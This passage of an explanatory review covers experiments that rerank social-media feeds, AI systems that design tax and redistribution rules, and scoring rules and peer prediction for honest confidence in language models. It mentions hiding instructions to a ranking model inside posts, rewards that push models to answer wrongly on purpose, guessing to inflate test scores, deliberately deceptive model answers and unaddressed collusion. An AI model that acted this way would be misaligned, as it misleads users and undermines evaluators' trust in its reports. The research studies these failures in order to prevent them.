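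Forty-seven of these people could move all 19 sliders. Their choices correlated with the personal values they had reported in a questionnaire, at 0.39 on average. X's ranking had favoured posts about pleasure and novelty. The sliders produced the largest increases in content about other people's welfare, nature and tolerance, with smaller ones for independence and novelty. Content about wealth, power, tradition and security increased much less. The order of posts in the new feeds was almost uncorrelated with X's order.

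These choices may partly reflect the set-up, because participants filled in the values questionnaire just before using the sliders. People who have just told researchers that they value caring may feel they should turn caring up. The experiment also lasted only one session, so it can't show whether anyone would keep such a feed, and recognising a feed doesn't mean preferring it.

### Longer tests

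The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a competition for algorithms that might improve social media's effects on society, ran a longer test. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2024) estimated that testing one algorithm would cost about $50,000, mostly to recruit and pay participants. Expert judges scored the entries, and the organisers tested five winners.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 9,386 desktop users to one of the five algorithms or a control group. A browser extension changed their feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the 2024 election. On average, the new algorithms reduced a predefined index of hostility between the parties. The organisers emphasise in their announcement, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, that this didn't require a loss of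 engagement.

Piccardi and colleagues measured attitudes the day after a week of treatment. They argue that persistence matters less if a platform applies the new ranking all the time. That is reasonable as long as people don't get used to the new feed and return to their old attitudes, a possibility they left open. Stray and colleagues' six-month test suggests that a continuing change to the ranking can still have an effect after months, but it doesn't show how long the effect would last once the old ranking returned.

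In an earlier experiment, during the 2020 election, researchers working with Meta replaced Facebook's ranking with a chronological feed for some users and found little effect on hostility between the parties. Jia and colleagues suggest their own intervention worked because it was stronger. Their feed was entirely political, whereas politics is a small part of most people's Facebook feeds, and they measured feelings immediately afterward. If they are right, ranking by this scale will matter most for people who see a lot of politics.

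Another approach targets what people believe about others. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* describes a field experiment on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build ranking algorithms. The redesigned ranking gave users a more accurate picture of political norms without making the platform less enjoyable.

### Whether the scale still measures the construct

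Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is supposed to measure. A feeling thermometer has construct validity if people who dislike the other party give lower answers, if those answers match other signs of dislike, such as not wanting a neighbour from that party, and if they don't just reflect a bad mood. Agreement between raters isn't enough, because two raters can agree perfectly when applying a rule that measures the wrong thing.

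Voelkel and his colleagues tested their scale as a measure of people. Rating posts is a different task, and a scale can be valid for one and not the other. Jia and colleagues' rules count "emotion or exaggeration" towards all eight components, which can produce odd results. Consider two more invented posts:

- "I'm heartbroken and FURIOUS that our children still can't drink the tap water." Taken literally, the rules give this post 14, because emotion alone earns a 2 on six components.
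- "If the other party wins in November, we should not accept the result." This post gets about 10, although it endorses almost word for word a statement that the survey uses to detect undemocratic attitudes.

GPT-4 also receives a definition of each component, so it may judge such posts more sensibly than the rules require. But the example shows how a score meant to measure antidemocratic attitudes can end up measuring angry language. Jia and colleagues recognise that anger can be a fitting response to injustice and that protest is part of politics. They want platforms to balance several values instead of pursuing one, and they expect others to improve the codebook.

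The experiments provide better evidence of validity than agreement between raters does. Changing how many high-scoring posts people saw changed how they felt about the other party, so the score picks out posts that affect animosity. The evidence for the other components is weaker. Support for undemocratic practices didn't change in the one study that reported on it, so a platform that adopted the score couldn't assume it was protecting elections.

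Another problem is that if a platform adopted the score permanently, publishers would learn what it penalises and adapt their posts, as they did when Facebook began to reward comments. The people who wrote the posts in these experiments had no reason to adapt because they didn't know about the new rankings. A campaign could ask a chatbot to remove the insults and capital letters from the first invented post, which would cut its score from 20 to about 10 without changing its message. Jia and colleagues also warn that people could attack the language model directly, for example by hiding instructions to it in a post.

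A platform can protect itself by keeping the survey separate from the ranking. It would rank posts by the model's scores, but regularly give a random group of users the old ranking and ask both groups how they feel about the opposing political party. If the new ranking no longer produced warmer feelings than the old one, the scores would have stopped working and the codebook would need revision.

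Ranking feeds by social-science scales depends on asking the right questions. In a lecture on the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, Budak (2026) describes how difficult it was to construct the project's outcome measures and how the project relied on toxicity scores, which are automated ratings of abusive language. Such scores would miss a polite call to ignore an election.

### Who chooses, and who would adopt it

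Jia and colleagues say that their method doesn't determine which values to use or who should choose them. A government could use the same four steps to demote posts that express distrust of its leaders and call the construct "social distrust." Like Anderson and colleagues, they reply that engagement ranking isn't neutral either, and add that an explicit score at least lets people see and dispute the choice of values. This reply is convincing only if the platform publishes its codebook, which would also make the score easier to game.

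Letting users choose avoids giving one authority that power, but it suits some objectives better than others. Hostility between parties is partly an externality, because a voter who comes to despise her opponents also makes life worse for them. When Milli and colleagues ranked posts by what readers said they wanted, readers saw fewer posts from political opponents. User control could therefore make the feed more satisfying without making people more tolerant. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far anyone can turn a value up or down relative to other users, so that nobody can silence an opposing value completely, though somebody would still have to set the limits.

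The choice of intervention also affects whether people accept it. Piccardi and colleagues moved posts down the feed without deleting any. Jia, who worked on both projects, told Northeastern Global News that the researchers were cautious about removal because of concerns about censorship. In the experiment on X, about three-quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience. That is good for usability, but a platform that secretly reordered political posts would struggle to defend itself once people found out.

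Platforms have little commercial reason to rank feeds by social-science scales. Jia and colleagues argue that reducing harm to society helps a platform survive in the long run, and that their results show no loss of engagement. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues are less optimistic. They expect platforms at most to add values to engagement ranking, and often to decide what to launch based on engagement. Facebook's refusal to extend its changes to the ranking formula at the expense of "meaningful social interactions" supports their view.

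Rating every post with a large language model would also be expensive, though Jia and colleagues suggest using its ratings to train a smaller, cheaper model. A browser extension doesn't need the platform's consent, but the one Piccardi and colleagues built works only on desktop computers and delayed the feed by about three seconds when people first opened it.

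## Systems that learn tax and redistribution rules

Researchers have trained AI systems to write rules that apply to everyone in a group. In one project, a system set taxes in a simulated economy and was rewarded for the economy's equality and prosperity. In another, a system divided up money and was rewarded for winning votes.

### An economy with a tax planner

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) simulated a small world in which four agents gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. A neural network makes each agent's decisions. The least skilled agent earns 11.3 coins per house and the most skilled 22.2. An agent's utility rises with its coins, though each extra coin adds less, and falls with its labour. Without being assigned jobs, the less skilled agents learned to gather and sell materials, and the most skilled agent learned to buy materials and build.

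Another network, the planner, sets the income tax. Each game has ten tax years. At the start of a year, the planner chooses a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and at the end it divides the revenue equally among the agents. Its inputs include the agents' incomes but not their skills.

The agents learn by trial and error how to maximise their utility under the current taxes, and the planner learns which taxes give the best results once the agents have adjusted. Each side's learning changes the problem the other faces, which makes training unstable. If the planner tried high taxes at random early on, for example, the agents might learn that work is never worth the effort. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained the agents without taxes first, then gradually raised the highest permitted rate from 10% to 100%.

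### Equality multiplied by productivity

The planner's reward came from a social welfare function, the product of equality and productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins. Equality comes from the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, and runs from 0 (one agent owns everything) to 1 (all own the same). For N agents,

equality = 1 − (sum of the gaps between all pairs of agents) / ((N − 1) × total coins).

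Suppose four agents own 10, 20, 30 and 40 coins. The six pairwise gaps add up to 100, so equality is 1 − 100/(3 × 100) = 2/3 and the score is 2/3 × 100 = 66.7. If the richest agent earns another 100 coins, the total doubles to 200, but the gaps add up to 400 and equality falls to 1/3, so the score is still 66.7.

This is no accident of the numbers. With four agents, multiplying out the formula gives

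score = 2 × poorest + 4/3 × second poorest + 2/3 × third poorest + 0 × richest.

The richest agent's coins add nothing to the planner's score unless taxes or trade pass them to others. Labour doesn't enter the score either, so an economy scores just as well if everyone works twice as long for the same coins. The method can use any welfare function, including the sum of utilities or the lowest utility, so a designer who disliked these features could choose another function.

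### The comparison with Saez's formula

Zheng and colleagues compared the planner with three alternatives: no taxes, American federal tax rates, and a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. Saez's formula sets the tax rate on an extra coin at a given income to

(1 − G) / (1 − G + αe).

Here G is the welfare weight of people above that income, relative to the average person. The number α is large when many people earn about that income and few earn more. The elasticity, *e*, measures how strongly people's incomes respond to taxes. A higher rate at one income level takes money from everyone above it but discourages extra work only among people near it. The best rate therefore depends on how many people are in each group and how much they respond.

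In the 2020 simulations, the planner scored 16% higher than Saez's formula, which came second. Compared with no taxes, the planner raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11%.

Part of this advantage may come from how the comparison was set up. The planner was trained on the score, while the formula used a related objective that weighted people by the inverse of their income. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), a revised version of the project, used the elasticity that worked best for the formula. It also tested a second objective, closer to the formula's, which averaged the agents' utilities with more weight on low earners. The table shows the planner's gains over the formula in the main simulated world.

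| Objective | Four agents | Ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| Equality × productivity | over 12% | 8.6% |
| Utility, weighted towards low earners | over 8% | 2% |

The revised version also included a much simpler economy that satisfies the formula's assumptions. In that economy, the planner learned almost the same taxes that the formula gives, which is good evidence that the training method works.

In the larger world, the formula wrongly assumes that one agent's response to taxes doesn't affect anyone else. When taxes on the best builder rise, that builder buys less wood and stone, prices fall, and the gatherers earn less even though their own tax rates haven't changed. A standard statistical estimate from the simulated incomes put the elasticity at about 0.87, but the formula did best with a value of about 3. If G is 0.25 and α is 1.5, the formula gives a tax rate of 36% with the lower elasticity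 and 14% with the higher one.

The agents also learned to avoid tax by alternating between high and low incomes. Suppose the rate is 50% on the first 100 coins in a year and 20% on the rest. An agent that earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 in tax, but one that earns 200 in the first year and nothing in the second pays 50 + 20 = 70. The planner still outperformed the alternatives when agents did this. Alternating would not reduce tax under the American rates, which rise with income.

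### A test with human players

In the 2020 paper, Zheng and colleagues also tested one of the learned tax schedules on people. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, played a version of the game in groups of four and earned real money according to their utility. The learned taxes did about as well as Saez's formula and the American rates on equality times productivity, and significantly better than no taxes. They did better than all three on a measure that gave more weight to poorer players.

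This is weaker support than it looks, because the researchers removed trading after failing to find an interface that people could use. Trade was the main reason the formula did badly in the simulations, so the test could not show whether the planner handles trade better than the formula when the traders are people. Players also blocked each other's access to wood and stone, which the AI agents hadn't learned to do. The later version of the paper left out the human results. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) call these results "somewhat equivocal" in *Deep mechanism design*, a review co-written by one of the AI Economist's creators.

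### A rule trained to win votes

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) built a system at DeepMind that designed a rule for sharing money. Its objective was to win the votes of the people who would live under the rule, because the researchers wanted to avoid choosing a welfare function themselves.

The experiments used a four-player investment game. In each of ten rounds, one player receives 10 coins and the other three each receive the same smaller amount (in one version, they also receive 10). Everyone decides privately how many coins to put into a common pool and keeps the rest. The pool grows by 60%, and a rule divides it among the players.

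Suppose Ana has 10 coins and contributes 6, Ben has 4 and contributes all of them, and Cal and Dee have 4 each and contribute nothing. The pool grows from 10 coins to 16. An egalitarian rule gives everyone a quarter of the pool. A libertarian rule gives each player 1.6 times what they put in. A liberal egalitarian rule divides the pool in proportion to the fraction of their coins each player contributed, which is 0.6 for Ana and 1 for Ben. The table shows what each player ends up with, including the coins they kept.

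| Player | Egalitarian | Libertarian | Liberal egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 + 4 = 8 | 4 + 9.6 = 13.6 | 4 + 6 = 10 |
| Ben | 0 + 4 = 4 | 0 + 6.4 = 6.4 | 0 + 10 = 10 |
| Cal and Dee, each | 4 + 4 = 8 | 4 + 0 = 4 | 4 + 0 = 4 |

Each rule has a weakness. Under the egalitarian rule, Ben gives the most relative to what he has and ends up with the least. Each coin he contributes returns him only 0.4, so he will probably stop. Under the libertarian rule, contributing always pays, but Ana's initial advantage grows. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, Ana ends up with 10 coins, the same as if she had contributed nothing, so she has little reason to keep contributing. People in the experiments responded in much this way. Contributions fell over time under the egalitarian rule and rose under the libertarian one. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the poorer players learned to contribute,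 while the richest player's contributions stayed flat.

Koster and colleagues searched for a more popular rule in four steps:

1. They collected data from about 4,000 pilot players and trained neural networks to imitate them, by predicting how many coins a person would contribute next.
2. They modelled how people vote. The best predictor was a player's payout divided by the coins she started with, so a simulated player was more likely to vote for the rule that paid her more by this measure.
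3. They trained another network to divide the pool in whatever way won the most simulated votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had beaten the other standard rules in a simulated tournament.
4. They tested the learned rule on new people, added the results to their data and repeated the process.

The learned rule resembles the liberal egalitarian one, but it returns almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half their coins. It therefore compensates players who start with less and punishes those who free-ride on others' contributions.

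In the final tests, groups played ten rounds under each of two rules and then voted. The rule for the bonus rounds was drawn at random in proportion to the votes, so nobody could gain by voting against their real preference.

| Rival | Votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|
| Egalitarian rule | 66% |
| Libertarian rule | 61% |
| Liberal egalitarian rule | about 54% |
| Trained human referees | 63% |

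The human referees had practised for up to an hour and earned £2 per vote. They tended to give too little to poorer players who contributed most of what they had.

The result against the liberal egalitarian rule depended on how unequal the players were. The learned rule won 64.5% of the votes when everyone had 10 coins, but only 43.5% when three of the players had 2. Koster and colleagues found no reliable difference between the rules when they combined the two most unequal versions of the game.

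### What a welfare function and a vote can miss

The AI Economist's designers chose its objective, equality multiplied by productivity, and the simulated agents had no say in it. Under this formula, extra money for the richest of four agents adds nothing to the score. The score also doesn't depend on how agents got their money. If one works all year and another rests, splitting their money equally still gives the highest score, whereas voters in the investment game preferred a rule that withheld money from people who contributed little.

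A vote can register such preferences, but it gives a majority power over everyone else. Suppose four players share a pool that contains 12 coins whatever they do. Three of them would gain by replacing an equal split of 3 coins each with one that gives them 4 each and the fourth player nothing, and the new split would win by three votes to one. The product of equality and productivity would fall from 12 to 8, so a rule that maximizes it would keep the equal split.

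In the investment game, the rich player had some protection because the others needed her contributions. Koster and colleagues saw this when they trained another system on simulated players who rationally maximised their own earnings, instead of players who imitated people. With unequal endowments, this second system learned to pay mainly the three poorer players. When real people played under its rule, the rich player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off, and 57% of participants preferred the original learned rule. A minority that has nothing the majority needs would lack this protection.

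Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a "tyranny of the majority". They consider it less serious in their game, where the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged, and suggest that designers could add constraints to protect particular groups. But somebody would have to choose the groups and the constraints, which would bring back some of the discretion the vote was meant to remove.

The designers still chose whom to recruit, which rules to offer as rivals and how to simulate votes. When two rules are nearly tied, maximising the simulated votes is almost the same as maximising the sum of players' payouts, each divided by that player's starting coins. One coin for a player who starts with 2 then counts as much as five coins for a player who starts with 10. This sum is also a welfare function, but its weights come from data on how people voted rather than from a designer's sense of fairness.

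The votes were also mostly self-interested. In a survey afterwards, the best predictor of someone's choice was which rule she thought would pay her more. Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, object to calling such a method democratic. They argue that democracy also requires leadership, organised groups that put their members' case, and public debate in which people may change their minds. A system that counts existing preferences leaves no room for such debate. Their objection is mainly to the name, but it also applies to the method, because players could not tell one another why they disliked a rule. Ana might have voted differently after hearing from Ben.

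### Deep mechanism design

Tacchetti and colleagues use the term "deep mechanism design" for training neural networks to find rules for auctions, taxes or shared resources. Economists usually derive such rules mathematically, which quickly becomes impossible as problems get more complex. Even the best way to auction two items to two bidders is only partly known. A neural network can search a huge range of rules without a proof, but the rules it finds lack the guarantees a proof would provide.

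Common-pool resources, such as fisheries, are an obvious application. Each fisher gains by catching more, but if all of them do, the stock collapses. Such situations often have several stable outcomes. Everyone may hold back, so that the fish survive, or everyone may overfish because the others do. A planner might be able to move people from the second outcome to the first. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a simulation of a related problem, the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each gain by betraying the other but do better if both cooperate. A planner that could pay or fine the players began by rewarding cooperation. As cooperation spread, the rewards became expensive, and the planner switched to punishing betrayal.

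Designers often need to predict how people will behave under a new rule when they only have data from old ones. One method, HCMD-zero, starts with a random rule and has people play under two slightly different versions of it, then vote between them. The designers use the results to train models to imitate the participants, use those models to improve the rule, and test it on new people. After about seven rounds, the rule was more popular than strong alternatives that people had designed. Designers don't have to choose good rival rules in advance, but they need a new group of participants for each round.

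Players could also try to manipulate the process, just as labellers with a stake in a model could. Tacchetti and colleagues point out that neither the training nor the rules it produces are guaranteed to resist this, unlike the strategyproof mechanisms that economists design by hand.

*Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) does offer a guarantee, but for a different kind of rule. A principal, such as an insurer, can't control what an agent does but can pay extra for particular actions. Suppose one action is worth 0.6 to the agent and 0.1 to the principal, and another is worth 0.4 to the agent and 0.8 to the principal. Without a payment, the agent chooses the first action, for a total value of 0.7. If the principal pays slightly more than 0.2 for the second, the agent switches and the total rises to 1.2. The payment doesn't affect the total because it only transfers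 value from the principal to the agent.

The principal doesn't know these values in advance, and the agent's actions also affect which situations arise later. Helou's method first estimates how large the payments need to be and then uses them to steer the agent. He proves that the total welfare lost, compared with the best possible result, grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average loss shrinks towards zero. For example, if the total loss grew with the square root of the number of rounds, it might be 10 after 100 rounds and 100 after 10,000, so the average loss would fall from 0.1 to 0.01 per round.

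The proof assumes that the agent explores and learns to respond sensibly to payments. Like Carroll's theorem about contracts, it also leaves out catastrophic actions, because every reward lies between 0 and 1.

### From small games to real policy

The simulated economies leave out most of what makes tax policy hard. The main experiments have four to ten agents, agents don't care about each other's welfare, and skill is a fixed number that determines what a house is worth. Tacchetti and colleagues note that the AI Economist's taxes exceeded 50% at every income level and reached 80% for some low earners. Few governments would consider such rates, and voters would probably reject them.

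Such a schedule would also be hard to defend because, according to Zheng and colleagues, the simulated economies are too complex for an intuitive explanation of the taxes. Koster and colleagues deliberately gave their system no memory of earlier rounds. Its rule depends only on the current round's contributions and endowments, so they could draw it as a simple chart. This made the rule easier to check, but it also meant the rule ignored whether someone had contributed generously in earlier rounds.

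The researchers warn against using their results as policy. Zheng and colleagues say theirs are not ready for the real world, and that someone could manipulate a future version to increase inequality and hide behind the AI system's authority. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021) applied the AI Economist to the trade-off between public health and employment in the Covid-19 pandemic, but doesn't endorse the policies it found. Koster and colleagues reject "AI government" and want elected representatives to decide whether to adopt any rule that a system proposes.

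Tax rules designed by more capable AI systems still need to be tested with people. *TaxAgent* (2025) used a large language model as the tax planner and reported a better balance between equality and productivity than Saez's formula. But this result also comes from a simulation, and the AI Economist's lead over the same formula largely disappeared when people played the game. A government could learn more from a small trial with real taxpayers, though the trial would have to run for years to show whether they change jobs, move away or find loopholes.

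## Scoring rules that reward honest uncertainty

The marking scheme of a test, like a tax schedule, changes behavior by changing incentives. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so developers who train a model to do well on such tests are teaching it to guess when it doesn't know the answer.

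### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that confident errors persist because of this marking scheme. They asked an open model for Kalai's birthday, told it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Some errors come from the first stage of training, when a model learns from a large body of text. Facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, so the model can't work out the ones it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage.

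Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but developers compare models on tests that don't reward it. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth may rate it below an answer with invented facts. Suppose two models each know 70% of the answers, and one admits it doesn't know the rest, while the other guesses and gets a tenth of them right. The guesser scores 73% and the honest model 70%. Adding one more test that penalises invented facts would leave the guesser ahead on all the others.

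Kalai and colleagues would rather change how the existing tests are marked. Each question would state a confidence threshold *t*, and a wrong answer would cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. An answer with a chance *c* of being right then earns, on average,

*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*c* − *t*)/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only if *c* is greater than *t*. A wrong answer costs 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. (The paper prints 2 for the middle case, but its own formula gives 3.) At a threshold of 0.9, the guess with a 10% chance loses 8 points on average.

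Some human exams also deduct marks for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did. Stating the threshold in the question lets a model adapt to it. If the penalty is hidden, whether a cautious model outscores a bold one will vary from test to test.

### Scoring a stated probability

An answer under this scheme shows only that the model's confidence is above the threshold. A developer who wants to know how far above can ask the model to state its confidence as a number, but then needs a scoring rule that gives the model the highest expected score for reporting its actual confidence.

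A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she actually believes. The meteorologist Glenn Brier published the best-known example for weather forecasts in 1950. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. In 1971, the statistician Leonard Savage gave a general treatment of such rules as a way to elicit people's beliefs.

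If the true chance is *p* and the forecaster reports *q*, her expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

Her report affects only the first term, which is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise. If the true chance is 0.6, the expected penalty is 0.24 for reporting 0.6 and 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40 for reporting 1.0.

Squaring the difference between forecast and outcome is essential. If the penalty were the absolute difference instead, a forecaster who believed an event had a 0.6 probability would face an expected penalty of 0.48 for reporting 0.6 but only 0.40 for reporting 1.0, so the rule would reward her for exaggerating.

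### The Brier score as a training reward

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) train language models to state a confidence *q* along with each answer. The reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − *q*)², and a wrong one earns −*q*².

Without that point, a model could get a perfect score by giving wrong answers with a confidence of zero. When Damani and colleagues trained on the Brier score alone, accuracy fell to zero. With the point, a model that honestly reports its chance *p* of being right earns *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*² on average, so its best choice is always the answer most likely to be right.

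Their main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, and 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset that requires combining facts from different paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so the model would often have good reason to be unsure. To measure calibration error, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy.

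| Model | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error | Accuracy on six unfamiliar tasks | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Rewarded for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Rewarded for calibration too | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On the familiar task, the calibration reward lowered accuracy by less than a point and almost eliminated the calibration error. On the unfamiliar tasks, which ranged from trivia to graduate-level science, it cut the error by more than half, but the remaining 21-point gap between confidence and accuracy is large. Results were similar with training on mathematics, where the error fell from 0.26 to 0.10 on mathematics and from 0.49 to 0.25 on other tasks.

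A model can have low calibration error without being able to tell which of its answers are wrong. A model that is right 62% of the time could state 62% confidence in every answer and have no calibration error. Its average Brier score would be 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.24. The model trained with the calibration reward scored 0.21 on HotpotQA, and the one trained only for right answers scored 0.37. Most of the improvement could therefore have come from lowering confidence in every answer, right or wrong.

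### Rewards for being wrong on purpose

A small change to a reward that combines accuracy and calibration can encourage a model to answer wrongly on purpose. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out which combinations do this. If a right answer earns one point and the Brier penalty counts double, an honest answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p*(2*p* − 1) on average. This is negative when *p* is below one half, so the model does better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns zero. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, has no limit on its penalty for confident errors. When it is added to the point for a right answer, a deliberately wrong answer earns more than an honest one whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%.

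Tan and colleagues tested these rewards on several small open models. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B on a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| With the Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| With the Brier score counted twice | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| With the logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

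The original reward left accuracy almost unchanged, which supports Damani and colleagues' result. The other two rewards lowered accuracy most on hard questions, relative to the starting accuracy, as the theory predicts. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, both reduced it to almost zero. But such a reward doesn't always cause a collapse. When Damani and colleagues tried the logarithmic score on HotpotQA with their larger model, the model still got 59.5% of the questions right.

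Other attempts to use the Brier reward have been less successful. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a run on a 14-billion-parameter model in which average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93, while accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81. The researchers had done little tuning, so the failure may be due more to their settings than to the reward.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that calibration improved during training while the model's confidence became a worse guide to which answers were right. The model tried only a few different confidence values for each question, so it had few alternatives to learn from. A preliminary round of supervised training doubled the number of values it tried and improved both measures.

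### Putting the threshold in the question

Developers can also train a model directly on the test that Kalai and colleagues propose. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that such training is closely related to using the Brier reward. Suppose a model states a confidence of 0.6, and the developer draws a threshold *t* at random between 0 and 1. If *t* is below 0.6, the answer earns 1 − *t* if right and −*t* if wrong, which is the earlier marking scheme with every score multiplied by 1 − *t*. If *t* is above 0.6, the answer counts as "I don't know". Twice the average score over all thresholds is 0.84 for a right answer and −0.36 for a wrong one, the same as the Brier reward.

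An earlier attempt to train a single model on many thresholds had failed because the model answered equally often whatever the threshold. He and colleagues trace this to a standard training step that compares several answers to the same question and divides their rewards by the spread of those rewards. If half the answers are right and half are wrong, the rewards are 1 and −1 at a threshold of 0.5, and 1 and −9 at 0.9. Subtracting the average leaves 1 and −1 in the first case, and 5 and −5 in the second. Dividing by the spread turns both into 1 and −1, so the larger penalty disappears.

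They left out the division and gradually scaled down the rewards at high thresholds so that a few huge penalties wouldn't dominate training. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions a 4-billion-parameter model declined rose from about 19% to about 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%. The model clearly responded to the threshold, but 81% is short of the 90% requested.

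The model still did badly on obscure facts, the kind that Kalai and colleagues began with. On SimpleQA-Verified, which tests such facts, its accuracy fell short of the threshold by 38 points on average, compared with 39 for a model trained only to answer correctly. The first model declined more of these questions, which halved its losses under the marking scheme, but the answers it did give were nearly always wrong.

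### Paying for reports that predict other reports

All these rewards require an answer key, or at least a second model that checks answers. Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, requires neither. It pays people for reports that help predict what others will report. It is related to the Bayesian truth serum, described earlier as a way to pay labellers.

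Suppose Rosa and Tom each read a chatbot's explanation of a legal case and report whether it is sound or flawed. Half of such explanations are sound, and each reader judges correctly 80% of the time, independently of the other. The mechanism has four steps:

1. Before seeing any report, it predicts a 50% chance that Tom will say "sound".
2. It uses Rosa's report to update the prediction. If she says "sound", Tom will agree with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. If she says "flawed", the prediction drops to 32%.
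3. It compares both predictions with Tom's actual report and pays Rosa the amount by which her report lowered the Brier score.
4. It pays Tom in the same way, using his report to predict hers.

If Rosa thinks the explanation is sound and says so, she earns 0.03 on average. If she says "flawed" instead, she loses 0.10, because the mechanism then predicts 32% when the true chance is 68%. The Brier score is proper, so she does best when the mechanism's prediction matches her own beliefs, which happens when she tells the truth.

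This depends on Tom being honest too. If both readers say "sound" every time without reading anything, each earns 0.15, almost five times what they earn for honest work. This is also an equilibrium, but their reports are uninformative.

Later mechanisms avoid rewarding such behaviour by comparing two people's reports on several questions and paying for mutual information, a measure of how much one set of reports reveals about the other. Someone who always says "sound" earns nothing because their reports reveal nothing. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) proves that three questions are too few for an unbiased measure of this kind if the number of questions is fixed in advance. With four or five questions and yes-or-no reports, essentially only one measure works. Mutual information still can't detect two people who consistently swap the words "sound" and "flawed", because their reports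 are just as informative as honest ones.

### Peer prediction for language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction to evaluate and train language models. Several models answer the same question. A separate expert model estimates the probability of one model's answer, first without seeing another model's answer and then after seeing it. The model whose answer was shown gets a score equal to the increase in the logarithm of that probability. If its answer raises the probability from 10% to 20%, its score is ln 2, or about 0.69. The procedure repeats this for every pair of models, and the expert never has to judge which answer is right.

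In the training experiment, the researchers first trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then collected answers from four copies of the original model, one of them instructed to deceive, and scored the answers using an expert model with only 135 million parameters. Training the damaged model to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones restored most of its lost accuracy. This worked better than asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly.

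They also tested how well the scores distinguished honest models from deceptive ones, using questions from 85 fields. Direct judging did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the size of the judge. Peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was over 100 times the judge's size, though it took more computing time than direct judging. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) tests a simpler variant, in which a language model only decides whether two texts come from the same source.

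Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is the highest-scoring equilibrium if the models and experts share the same prior beliefs about how answers are related. Their proof doesn't cover collusion. It also assumes that the expert's predictions are accurate, but the expert in the training experiment was a fixed model that didn't learn from the answers it saw. If every participant answered with the same odd sentence, such an expert might assign it a low probability at first and a high one after seeing it once, and so give everyone a high score.

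### When everyone makes the same mistake

Peer prediction has more trouble with errors that reporters share. Suppose Rosa notices a subtle mistake in the explanation and knows that Tom has an 80% chance of missing it. On average, she loses 0.14 by reporting "flawed" and gains 0.08 by reporting "sound". The mechanism assumes that reporters' errors are independent, so it rewards her for hiding a mistake that Tom probably missed.

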